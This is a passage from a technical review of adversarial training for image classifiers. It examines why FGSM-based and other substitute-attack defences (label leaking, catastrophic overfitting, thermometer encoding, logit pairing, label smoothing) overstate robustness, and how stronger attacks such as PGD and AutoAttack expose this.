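$$x' = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\big)$$

They tested the network with this attack and with two iterative attacks that take steps of size 1 (20 steps at an epsilon of 16). Like the first attack, one of the iterative attacks aims for the least likely class. The other, the Basic Iterative Method, raises the loss for the correct class. The table gives accuracy on the 50,000 validation images.

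| Test attack | Training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | Ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One step, least likely class | Adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, least likely class | Ordinary | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative, least likely class | Adversarial | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
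| Basic Iterative Method | Ordinary | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Basic Iterative Method | Adversarial | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

The defence appears to work well against the attack used in training. It reduced clean accuracy by less than one point and brought accuracy under attack to within a few points of clean accuracy. Against the targeted iterative attack, it raised accuracy by about one point at an epsilon of 8. The Basic Iterative Method left even the undefended network with about 26% accuracy, so it was a weak attack and the targeted attack is the better test of the defence. In hindsight, the second row also shows a warning sign, because accuracy hardly changed as epsilon grew eightfold.

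Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples but saw no benefit, and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. They concluded that the defence still gave some indirect protection against black-box attackers, because iterative examples rarely transferred between networks. Among targeted iterative examples that fooled one Inception v3 network, only 13% fooled a second copy, compared with 56% for FGSM.

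FGSM training failed even more clearly on CIFAR-10, where the smaller of Mądry and colleagues' two FGSM-trained networks had an accuracy of 87.4% on clean images and 90.9% under FGSM. Under PGD its accuracy was 0.0%, the same as that of the wide network described earlier. The same small network without any defence had 0.8% accuracy under PGD, so FGSM training had not helped against that attack. The small FGSM-trained network had an average loss of 0.0115 on its own training attack, compared with 1.11 for the small network trained on PGD. A developer who compared only these losses would have preferred the FGSM-trained network, although the PGD-trained one had 43.7% accuracy under PGD.

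### Label leaking

Both FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 networks did better on adversarial examples than on clean images. Kurakin and colleagues saw the same effect, which they called label leaking, on ImageNet when they trained and tested with ordinary FGSM. Accuracy was 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% under FGSM at an epsilon of 8. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, so the network can learn to infer the label from the change FGSM makes to the image.

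A small example shows how. Suppose a network chooses between classes A and B by adding two numbers. The first, $g$, is its evidence from the picture. The second is its response to the change $d$ in one corner pixel, where $d$ can range from −1 to 1:

$$r(d) = -d + 3d^3$$

The network answers A if the total is positive and B otherwise. Near $d=0$, brightening the corner lowers the total, so FGSM brightens the corner of every A image and darkens the corner of every B image. But a full step gives $r(1)=2$ for A images and $r(-1)=-2$ for B images, so the attack pushes the network towards the correct answer in both cases.

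The network misclassifies an A image with $g=-1$. FGSM with the correct label moves the image to $d=1$, which raises the total to 1, so the network now gets it right. If the attack used the network's own answer, B, it would move the image to $d=-1$, where the total is −3 and the network is still wrong. The network is also easy to fool, because an A image with $g=0.2$ has a total of −1.8 at $d=-1$ and is misclassified there, but FGSM moves the image in the other direction.

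Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies the adversarial example made with the correct label but misclassifies the one made without it. They re-examined Goodfellow and colleagues' handwritten digit classifier and found that it leaked 79 labels among 10,000 test images at an epsilon of 0.3. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than the leak corrected.

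The effect disappeared when they trained and tested with the least-likely-class attack. It also disappeared with an iterative method, presumably because taking many steps makes the result less predictable. They advise against measuring robustness with single-step attacks that use the correct label, and suggest using the network's most likely class instead. However, a network trained with that substitution had an accuracy of only 40.9% under ordinary FGSM at an epsilon of 8, compared with 37.9% for a network without adversarial training.

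### Two ways to make the training loss small

Label leaking doesn't explain the ImageNet result in the first table, because that training attack never used the correct label. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, gave a more general explanation. As noted earlier, training can lower the loss at the point that the attack returns, $x_1$, without making the network robust. They distinguish two solutions:

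$$\text{robust:}\quad L(x_1) \approx \max_{\delta\in S} L(x+\delta) \approx 0$$

$$\text{degenerate:}\quad L(x_1) \ll \max_{\delta\in S} L(x+\delta)$$

Tramèr and colleagues looked for signs of the degenerate solution in the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. They used 1,000 random test images and approximated the true maximum loss with the loss that an iterative attack reached.

| Measurement | Ordinary training | Single-step training |
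|---|---|---|
| Single-step loss as a share of the iterative attack's loss | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step changes | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average size of the gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The gradient was larger after single-step training, so the loss around the images was steep rather than flat. But it sloped in directions that were of little use to an attack.

Tramèr and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made on the adversarially trained network were weaker against other networks. Examples made on an ordinary Inception v3 left the newer Inception v4 with 60.8% accuracy, while examples made on the adversarially trained Inception v3 left it with 68.9%. Adversarial training had therefore made the attack produce weaker examples, as well as teaching the network to resist strong ones.

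To get around the misleading gradient at the image, they added a small random step before computing it:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\xi), \qquad x' = \tilde{x} - (\epsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\tilde{x}} L(\theta,\tilde{x},y_{LL})\big)$$

Here $\xi$ is random noise. With $\epsilon=16/256$ and $\alpha=\epsilon/2$, this attack reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 73.4% to 35.2% while computing only one gradient. An attack with two gradient steps reduced it only to 41.7%, so a random first step was more effective against this network than a gradient step. Against the ordinary network, the two-step attack was stronger, reducing accuracy to 13.7%, compared with 20.0% for the attack with the random step.

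The black-box protection was also weaker than Kurakin and colleagues had supposed. Single-step examples made on an undefended Inception v4 lowered the trained network's accuracy to 63.7%, almost ten points below its accuracy under the white-box version of the same attack. Kurakin and colleagues were right that multi-step examples transfer poorly, but an attacker could transfer single-step ones instead.

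### Ensemble adversarial training

The degenerate solution is possible because the network being trained also determines how strong its training examples are. In ensemble adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues generated some of the examples on fixed, pre-trained networks, choosing at random for each batch between these and the current network. Changes to the current network's weights could not weaken the examples from the fixed networks, so resisting those examples required some real robustness.

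They then transferred adversarial examples from three networks that had not been used in training, using five kinds of attack. The table shows accuracy at an epsilon of 16/256, with the strongest transferred attack in the last column. Inception ResNet v2 is the more accurate of the two architectures.

| Network | Training | Clean | Single-step, white-box | Strongest transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
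| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| Inception v3 | Single-step | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, three fixed networks | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 80.4% | 49.3% | 55.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Single-step | 80.2% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ensemble | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

Ensemble training improved robustness to transferred attacks by more than seven points on both architectures. The Inception ResNet v2 network also came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition in which other teams supplied the attacks.

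Tramèr and colleagues claimed robustness only to black-box attacks, and of those they tested only transfer attacks. They reported that white-box iterative and random-start attacks succeeded about as often against their network as against the single-step-trained network, which had kept 1.5% accuracy under the targeted iterative attack. A white-box PGD test therefore confirms a weakness they had already disclosed, and would refute only someone else's claim that the method gives white-box robustness. They also noted that an attacker who could query the network for its class scores might estimate the gradient and use it to fool the network. Their transfer tests didn't cover this kind of attack.

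Their measurements do suggest that the method reduces gradient masking. On Inception v3, the single-step attack reached 18% of the iterative attack's loss after ensemble training, close to the 19% for ordinary training. However, gradients that are less misleading make an attack easier to run and don't by themselves make a network robust.

### How the collapse happens

The early studies mostly tested finished networks, so they couldn't show whether FGSM training had failed from the start. Wong, Rice and Kolter showed in 2020 that robustness often grows for a while during training and then suddenly disappears, a failure called catastrophic overfitting.

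The closest measurements come from Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. Pan trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at an epsilon of 8/255. In three runs with different random seeds, the collapse came between epochs (passes through the training images) 19 and 21. Measured once per epoch, accuracy on validation images under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% without a reliable warning. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. The table compares the last weights saved before the collapse with the next set.

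| Measurement | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under 10-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine similarity between the training attack and PGD | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Meanwhile, accuracy also rose under FGSM, and it rose to 86% under three-step PGD. These measurements and the findings of Tramèr and colleagues suggest the following sequence.

1. At first, the loss is nearly linear around each image. FGSM finds changes that really do raise the loss, and training on them makes the network more robust.
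2. The loss begins to curve around some images, so the full-size step passes over the region where the network is wrong, as it did in the one-number example earlier. In Pan's runs, the cosine similarity between the training attack and PGD fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy dropped.
3. For these images, FGSM now returns harmless examples with a low loss. The weight updates no longer correct the network's errors in the region that the step passed over.
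4. The problem spreads to more images, starting with those the network classified by a small margin.
5. Eventually nearly all the training examples are harmless. The network is in effect training on clean images, so its clean accuracy rises while its robustness disappears.

Pan tested the fourth step on 1,000 validation images. About 16% of the images that were robust at the start lost robustness at least 100 batches before the median image. These early failures had a median margin of 1.02 on the clean image, compared with 1.62 for the others. A second, independently trained network lost robustness on the images in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

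The training loss gives almost no sign of any of this. Pan kept a running average $\bar{w}$ of the weights $w$, updated after every batch by

$$\bar{w} \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar{w} + 0.0005\,w$$

which mostly reflects the last few thousand batches. The averaged network kept 44–46% accuracy under ten-step PGD throughout the collapse. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones and ran the training attack afresh at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level all the way. On the lines that ended at collapsed weights, the network lost between 69% and 77% of its PGD accuracy.

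### What this means for the test attack

Three-step PGD failed as a test even though it is iterative. Its three steps of 2/255 could move a pixel at most 6/255 from its original value, short of the 8/255 limit. Developers are tempted to use such short attacks to monitor training because they need little compute.

A fifty-step attack can also use too few steps or the wrong loss. Pan developed a single-step training method that penalises differences between the network's scores on clean and adversarial images. Without further protection, training collapsed in two of four runs. The table shows the two collapsed runs, along with healthy runs from the same seeds.

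| Run | Clean | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1, healthy | 80.62% | 54.43% | 50.40% |
| Seed 1, collapsed | 92.58% | 25.62% | 7.57% |
| Seed 2, healthy | 79.35% | 54.52% | 50.61% |
| Seed 2, collapsed | 92.37% | 24.61% | 7.48% |

AutoAttack lowered the measured accuracy by about four points more than PGD on the healthy networks, and by 17 or 18 points more on the collapsed ones. An evaluator who ran only 50-step PGD might describe a collapsed network as modestly robust. A single-step defence therefore needs the full PGD test described earlier, with restarts and more than one loss, followed by AutoAttack.

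The sudden rise in clean accuracy to 92% in this table, near the level of an undefended network, is another clue, because adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. But clean accuracy doesn't always rise when a network collapses. In the ImageNet results below, an FGSM-trained network that collapsed at an epsilon of 6/255 had a clean accuracy of 48.55%, almost the same as the 48.50% of a healthy network trained at 4/255.

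The evaluator should attack the exact weights that the developer intends to release, since 100 more batches of training can remove most of the robustness. Training with several seeds also makes sense, but even four runs without a collapse are weak evidence that the method is stable. As Pan acknowledges, if each run had a 53% chance of collapsing, all four would still avoid it about 5% of the time.

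Monitoring during training can miss a collapse as well. One of Pan's collapsed runs kept 59.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD on the validation images, but only 25.6% under 50-step PGD on the test images. Pan suggests that the network had memorised the validation images, which would be odd because they are held out of training. The validation attack also used fewer steps, so a weak attack might explain part of the gap. Running the same attack on both sets would help settle the question.

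### Random starts and gradient alignment

The two best-known remedies change how the network's gradient behaves around the image. Wong, Rice and Kolter added random noise $\eta$ to each image before the FGSM step, drawing each pixel's noise uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$:

$$\delta = P\big(\eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y))\big)$$

Here $P$ keeps each pixel's change between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, and the step size $\alpha$ is about $\epsilon$ or slightly more. As in a PGD test, the random start means the attack doesn't rely on the gradient at the image itself.

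A random start doesn't remove the problem, because the attack still takes only one large step. Tramèr and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with their random-step attack. The network correctly classified more than 90% of the training examples produced by that attack, but only 18.0% of examples from 20-step PGD. Wong and colleagues' version works better, but it also tends to collapse at larger values of epsilon.

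Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy from 2020, known as GradAlign, penalises the network when its gradient changes direction near the image. It adds a multiple of this term to the training loss:

$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)$$

The term is zero if the two gradients point the same way, and this alignment makes a single large step more reliable. GradAlign addresses the weakness more directly than a random start does, but it requires extra gradient computations. In a benchmark that Pan quotes, AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation between runs of 5.3 points with random starts and 0.6 points with GradAlign, which suggests that the extra computation makes the results somewhat more stable.

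Another approach, by Lin, Yu and Liu (2023), penalises "abnormal" adversarial examples, on which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. A step past the high-loss region would produce such examples, so they are a sensible early target. The approach isn't reliable, though. In the same benchmark, one version averaged 8.7% AutoAttack accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced form of ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 11.7 points, evidently because only some runs had collapsed.

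### Is a concentrated gradient the cause?

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, trace the collapse to gradients in which a few pixels dominate. They measure this concentration with a participation ratio, which estimates how many of the $d$ pixel values contribute meaningfully to the gradient $g$:

$$PR_1 = \left(\frac{\lVert g\rVert_1}{\lVert g\rVert_2}\right)^2, \qquad \cos\big(g,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big) = \sqrt{\frac{PR_1}{d}}$$

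For a four-pixel gradient of (1, 1, 1, 1), the ratio is 4 and the cosine is 1. For (7, 1, 1, 1), the ratio is about 1.9 and the cosine about 0.69. FGSM takes the same step in both cases, although most of the slope in the second comes from one pixel. The other three pixels move just as far for little gain, which takes the image further from the point where the gradient was accurate.

On CIFAR-10, Mehouachi and Jabari found that the participation ratio dropped sharply when catastrophic overfitting began. Their remedy replaces the L-infinity step with a step for a norm between L2 and L-infinity. For each image, it chooses a norm closer to L2 when the gradient is concentrated in a few pixels, so that pixels with small gradients change less.

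They tested it by adversarially fine-tuning pretrained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for 15 epochs. The table gives accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. The figures for the first three methods come from an earlier paper, so small differences may reflect other training details.

| Training attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.21% | 25.86% | 0.08% |
| FGSM with a random start | 36.86% | 25.12% | 16.49% |
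| FGSM with stronger, unclipped noise | 38.07% | 26.28% | 17.12% |
| Adaptive norm | 37.94% | 28.35% | 19.79% |

Plain FGSM training did as well as the other methods at 2/255 but lost almost all its robustness at 6/255. This fits Mądry and colleagues' explanation that the loss is often close to linear over a small perturbation set, so FGSM and PGD find similar examples there.

The adaptive norm clearly helps at the largest epsilon, but the evidence that concentration causes the collapse is less convincing. A ratio that drops as the collapse begins could be a cause or a symptom. Mehouachi and Jabari also got the idea from seeing that training with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 collapsed, while training with an L2 limit of 32/255 didn't. On a CIFAR-10 image, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 443/255, nearly 14 times the L2 limit. The smaller changes alone might have kept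 the L2 training stable.

They also argue that random noise helps by spreading the gradient over more pixels. However, their lemma is about noise added directly to the gradient, while a random start adds noise to the image. Noise in the image changes the gradient in a way that depends on the network, so the lemma doesn't establish that random starts work for this reason.

### Is it a drift of the weights?

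Pan explains the collapse as a drift in the network's weights. The training loss barely changes along the path he measured towards the collapsed network, so training does almost nothing to stop the weights from moving that way, and random variation between batches can carry them along it. Once the network has lost its robustness, it does not recover because training does not push the weights back.

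The remedy is to measure accuracy under ten-step PGD after each epoch and, if that accuracy falls more than eight points below its best value, replace the weights with their running average. In one run, this gave a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61%. Raising the threshold to ten points in the same run delayed the reset by one epoch, by which time the average already included some of the damaged weights, and the final accuracy was 7.94%. Resetting at a fixed epoch, without measuring robustness, gave 49.99% on the same seed. The reset itself therefore seems to restore robustness, provided it happens early enough.

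The evidence that the guard makes training reliable is weaker. None of the four guarded runs collapsed, compared with two of the four unguarded runs. But the guard fired in only one guarded run, on seed 2. On seed 1, the unguarded run collapsed and the guarded run did not, even though it had no resets, so the guard can't explain the difference. Pan notes that adding measurements to a run can alter its random choices and change which seeds collapse.

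The theory has problems too. It assumes that the drift has no consistent direction, so averaging cancels it out. Pan says that this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, the method he measured in detail, and the guard didn't restore full robustness there. The mathematics is informal, and one proposition assumes that the drift is stationary while also letting it grow without limit. If the weights did wander at random, their plain running average would also wander, only more slowly.

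Pan's measurements are useful even without the theory. They show that the training loss was no lower just after the collapse, so the network hadn't simply found a better solution to the training problem. Mądry and colleagues' finished networks suggest that the loss can become very small later, once the training examples are harmless.

These accounts are more compatible than they seem because they describe different parts of the same event. Gradient alignment and concentration concern how poorly a single-step attack searches around an image, while weight drift concerns why training doesn't correct the error. The failure of the single step has the strongest support, since Pan and Tramèr et al. measured it directly in different networks. Its cause is less certain. A successful remedy isn't enough to identify the cause, because any change that strengthens the training attack or shrinks the perturbations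 could prevent the collapse.

### When single-step training works

Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, found that fine-tuning with FGSM is much more stable when the network starts out robust. They used a Swin transformer, an image classifier that other researchers had already made robust by adversarial training. They fine-tuned it on Caltech256, a set of photographs of everyday objects, for 40 epochs with either FGSM or seven-step PGD, and compared the best accuracy each version reached under ten-step PGD.

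When all the weights were fine-tuned, FGSM scored 0.9 points below PGD at an epsilon of 4/255 and 0.3 points below at 8/255. The gap grew to 3.2 points at 12/255, where overfitting began, and to 10 points at 16/255. When only the final classification layer was trained, FGSM never collapsed, even at 32/255. Averaged over several datasets, its robustness was 0.39 points lower than PGD's at 4/255 and 1.39 points lower at 8/255, but it took about a quarter of the training time.

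Zhao and Bagchi suggest that robust starting weights keep the network away from the degenerate solution, and that training fewer weights gives it less freedom to reach that solution. The final-layer result supports the second claim. Their comparison with training from scratch is harder to interpret, because the network that collapsed was a ResNet-50 and not a transformer. The ImageNet experiment in the last table also started from pretrained weights and still collapsed at 6/255. Mehouachi and Jabari don't describe those weights as adversarially trained, so a robust start may matter more than pretraining in general. Testing that would require fine-tuning the same architecture from adversarially trained weights and from ordinary pretrained ones.

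The usual remedies, a random start and GradAlign, made little difference in this setting. At 8/255, robust accuracy averaged over four fine-tuning methods was 53.68% with plain FGSM, 53.28% with a random start and 53.68% with GradAlign, which took 51% longer. If the single step already finds strong adversarial examples, these remedies can add little.

These comparisons use the best epoch under ten-step PGD, so they show how much robustness FGSM can reach but could miss a later collapse. The accuracy curves over all 40 epochs are better evidence of stability, and for the final layer they stayed level at every epsilon. Because 50-step PGD overstated the accuracy of Pan's collapsed networks by at least 17 points, the final weights of an FGSM-tuned network need the same strong tests as those of a network trained from scratch.

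## Defences trained on other iterative or substitute attacks

Training on attacks with several gradient steps makes it harder for a network to resist an attack only because one large step overshoots, but it doesn't guarantee robustness. The defences below trained on attacks with up to ten steps, on stored examples, or with altered labels and losses. Several lost most of their measured accuracy under PGD with better settings.

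### Thermometer encoding

An ordinary network reads each pixel value as a single number. Buckman (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, replaced that number with a row of ones and zeros, to stop the network from behaving almost linearly. For a pixel value $x$ and $l$ levels, digit $k$ of the row is

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With ten levels, a pixel at 0.66 becomes 1111110000. If epsilon is 0.031, the attacker can move this pixel between 0.629 and 0.691, which crosses no threshold, so the network's input stays the same. A pixel at 0.68 can reach 0.711, which turns the seventh digit into a 1. The attacker can therefore choose only between a few separate encodings for each pixel, and the gradient with respect to the pixel value is zero almost everywhere.

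Since ordinary PGD couldn't produce training examples for such a network, the developers built a substitute called logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). It scores every level a pixel can take, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and feeds the network the weighted average of the levels' encodings. This average changes smoothly with the scores, so the attack can use gradients to update them. As the attack runs, it shifts each pixel's weight onto a single level.

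The developers trained on seven steps of LS-PGA and reported about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 0.031, up from a previous best of 50%. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% and then attacked the pixels directly with PGD, replacing each jump in the encoding with a smooth ramp when computing gradients.

| Network | Test attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding, no adversarial training | LS-PGA | 50% |
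| Encoding, no adversarial training | Repaired PGD | 0% |
| Encoding, trained on LS-PGA | LS-PGA | 80% |
| Encoding, trained on LS-PGA | Examples transferred from a PGD-trained model | 67% |
| Encoding, trained on LS-PGA | Repaired PGD | 30% |
| PGD training, no encoding | PGD | 47% |

The 67% comes from the developers' own black-box test, which had already shown, by the upper-bound argument, that the white-box figure was at least 13 points too high. A black-box attack that succeeds more often than a white-box one is also one of the five warning signs of hidden gradients.

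LS-PGA was probably weak because it computes gradients at inputs that no image can produce. An equal blend of 1111110000 and 1111111000 has 0.5 as its seventh digit, and the network's response to 0.5 need not lie between its responses to 0 and 1. The gradient at the blend can then favour the wrong level. Training corrected only the mistakes that LS-PGA found, so the repaired attack could exploit the others.

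Training on LS-PGA raised accuracy under the repaired attack from 0% to 30%, but plain PGD training achieved more without any encoding. These figures don't show whether the encoding itself lowers accuracy or only the attack used in training does. Separating the two would require training a thermometer network on the repaired attack.

### Cascade adversarial training

Cascade adversarial training also avoids running an iterative attack on the current network, but much less was claimed for it. The method trains one model, runs an iterative attack on it, and adds the resulting examples to the training set. It then trains a second model on the enlarged set, using only single-step attacks to make new examples, and penalises that model for giving a clean image and its adversarial version different class scores.

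As in ensemble adversarial training, the second model can't weaken the stored examples by changing its own gradients. But because the stored examples don't change as the model trains, only the single-step attack can target new weaknesses that appear during training.

The developers tested the resulting model with the Carlini-Wagner attack and reported 16% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.015. Athalye and colleagues could not lower that accuracy further, but they pointed out that PGD training keeps over 70% accuracy at the same epsilon.

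Cascade training's claim survived re-evaluation because its developers had already run a good attack and published the low accuracy they found. This does not make it a better defence than thermometer encoding. The LS-PGA-trained thermometer network's claim did not hold up, but the network still had 30% accuracy under a strong attack at twice the epsilon.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, scaled PGD training to ImageNet and found that it gave only 3.9% accuracy under attack. They then added a term that asks the network to produce similar scores for an image $x_i$ and its adversarial version $\tilde{x}_i$:

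$$J + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\lVert f(x_i)-f(\tilde{x}_i)\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $J$ is the usual training loss on a batch of $m$ images, $f$ gives the class scores, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) raised accuracy to 27.9% at an epsilon of 16/255, measured as the lowest accuracy across a suite of eight attacks.

All eight attacks were short, with at most ten steps. The multi-step attacks used steps of at most 2/255, so they could move a pixel no more than 20/255 from its starting point, while crossing the whole allowed range takes 32/255. All eight were also targeted, as Athalye and colleagues had recommended for ImageNet. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) objected that this recommendation was meant for attackers. Forcing one particular wrong answer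 is more impressive than forcing any wrong answer, but resisting only targeted attacks is weaker evidence of robustness than resisting untargeted ones.

Engstrom and colleagues began with the developers' own evaluation code. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 was enough to lower accuracy significantly. They then ran their own PGD for up to 1,000 steps or until it converged, and the model classified 0.6% of images correctly under targeted attack and 0.1% under untargeted attack.

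They attacked the ImageNet model that the ALP developers released. The developers accepted the result but said in private correspondence that the published figures came from other, unreleased models. The 0.6% result therefore refutes only a claim about the released model, but the ten-step evaluation of the unreleased models is still too weak to support the 27.9% figure.

Plots of the loss around individual images showed that the ALP network's loss surface was lower and bumpier near the image than an undefended network's. PGD needed more steps to get through this region, but at 16/255 it still reduced both networks to near 0% accuracy, so ALP had mostly made the attack slower.

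#### A larger test of logit pairing

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) noted in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that Engstrom and colleagues had tested a single model whose main loss used only clean images, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining ALP with adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues therefore trained several versions and attacked them using PGD with many restarts, searching over step sizes and numbers of steps. The table gives accuracy on Tiny ImageNet under targeted attack at an epsilon of 16. Epsilon and step sizes are on the 0–255 scale.

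| Training | Clean | 10 steps of 2 | 400 steps of 4 | The same, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALP model released by its developers | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Half clean, half PGD examples | 46.3% | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Half clean, half PGD examples, with ALP | 45.2% | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| PGD examples only | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| PGD examples only, with ALP | 37.0% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

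The released model ranks first under the short attack but last under the long attack with restarts. Its high clean accuracy can't be fairly compared with that of Mosbach and colleagues' models, because they trained theirs from scratch, while the released model's developers fine-tuned it from a network trained on full ImageNet.

ALP still raised accuracy under attack in some settings. With the half-and-half mixture, it added about four points under the strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on clean images plus ALP kept 10.7% accuracy, compared with 6.7% for one trained only on PGD examples. Each figure comes from 1,000 images, so chance could explain a difference of a point or less, but probably not four points. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether the gain is real robustness or the result of a distorted loss surface that even their attack didn't fully overcome.

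Kannan and colleagues also proposed two methods that take little computation and need no adversarial examples during training. Clean logit pairing trains the network to give similar scores to two random clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large scores. Neither gave real protection. On handwritten digits, a network trained with logit squeezing kept 70.6% accuracy under the usual 40-step PGD, 39.0% under 200 larger steps, and 5.0% when Mosbach and colleagues repeated the longer attack from 10,000 starting points.

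Ten thousand restarts sounds excessive, but for some images only a rare starting point led to a high loss.

A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a warning sign that the defence hides its gradients, but the digit results suggest that poor attack settings can also produce this sign. SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from queries, reduced the squeezed network's accuracy to 54.1%, compared with 70.6% for default PGD. It also beat default PGD on the PGD-trained network, 92.9% to 95.2%. There, poor default settings are the likelier explanation, since PGD with larger and more numerous steps did slightly better than SPSA. An evaluator who sees this sign should tune PGD before deciding that the defence hides its gradients.

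### Label smoothing

Label smoothing has a similar effect to logit squeezing, and many developers use it for reasons that have nothing to do with attacks. The network no longer learns to give the correct class a probability of 1. With $K$ classes and a smoothing factor $\alpha$, the target for each class becomes

$$y_k^{LS} = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With ten classes and $\alpha=0.9$, the correct class has a target of 0.19 and every other class 0.09. The training loss is lowest when the correct score exceeds each of the others by $\log(0.19/0.09)$, or about 0.75. Without smoothing, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

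*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compares a wide CIFAR-10 network trained this way, without adversarial examples, to a PGD-trained network at an epsilon of 8/255.

| Test attack | Label smoothing only | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD, 10 steps of $\epsilon/5$ | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD, 20 steps of $\epsilon/10$ | 74.83% | 51.24% |
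| PGD, 40 steps of $\epsilon/20$ | 73.15% | 51.14% |
| A different target class at each of 18 restarts | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| 20 restarts from diversified starting points | 0.15% | 49.13% |

An evaluator who stopped at 20-step PGD would have thought this network far more robust than the PGD-trained one. The last attack in the table picks starting points that spread out the model's scores, so its runs go in different directions. Fu and colleagues concluded that changing the starting points helped the attack most, followed by taking larger steps and then changing the loss. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss in 20-step PGD left accuracy almost unchanged, at 74.10%.

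Their explanation is that smoothing compresses the scores and moves the boundaries between classes, so following the gradient from the image reaches fewer boundaries within epsilon. Compression alone can't be the reason. If smoothing only divided every score by ten, the gradient of the margin loss would keep its direction, and L-infinity PGD, which uses only the signs of the gradient, would take exactly the same steps. Smoothing must also change the shape of the loss surface, as their one-dimensional illustration assumes.

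In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) studied label smoothing in adversarial training. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a large random start followed by one FGSM step. Without smoothing, the model had 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Increasing the smoothing inflated accuracy under the same attack to about 75%. The inflation was much smaller when they trained on ten gradient steps instead of one.

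They argue that smoothing weakens the gradients used in training, which leaves the loss flat near the training images. The proof they sketch doesn't hold in general. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to that class's score is −0.01, but with a smoothed target of 0.19 it is 0.80. Their experiment is better evidence than the proof because it varies the smoothing while keeping the rest of the training fixed.

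Naseer and colleagues point out that feature scattering, whose accuracy PGD also overstated, relies on heavy label smoothing too. They consider this kind of masking subtle enough to avoid the usual warning signs, although Fu and colleagues' network did show one, as FGSM fooled it more often than 20-step PGD did. Moderate smoothing seems harmless, since Naseer and colleagues cite work in which a small amount slightly improved robustness and a large amount reduced it.

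### TRADES at some settings

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, is one of the most widely used forms of adversarial training, and many newer methods build on it. It minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big) + \beta\,\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

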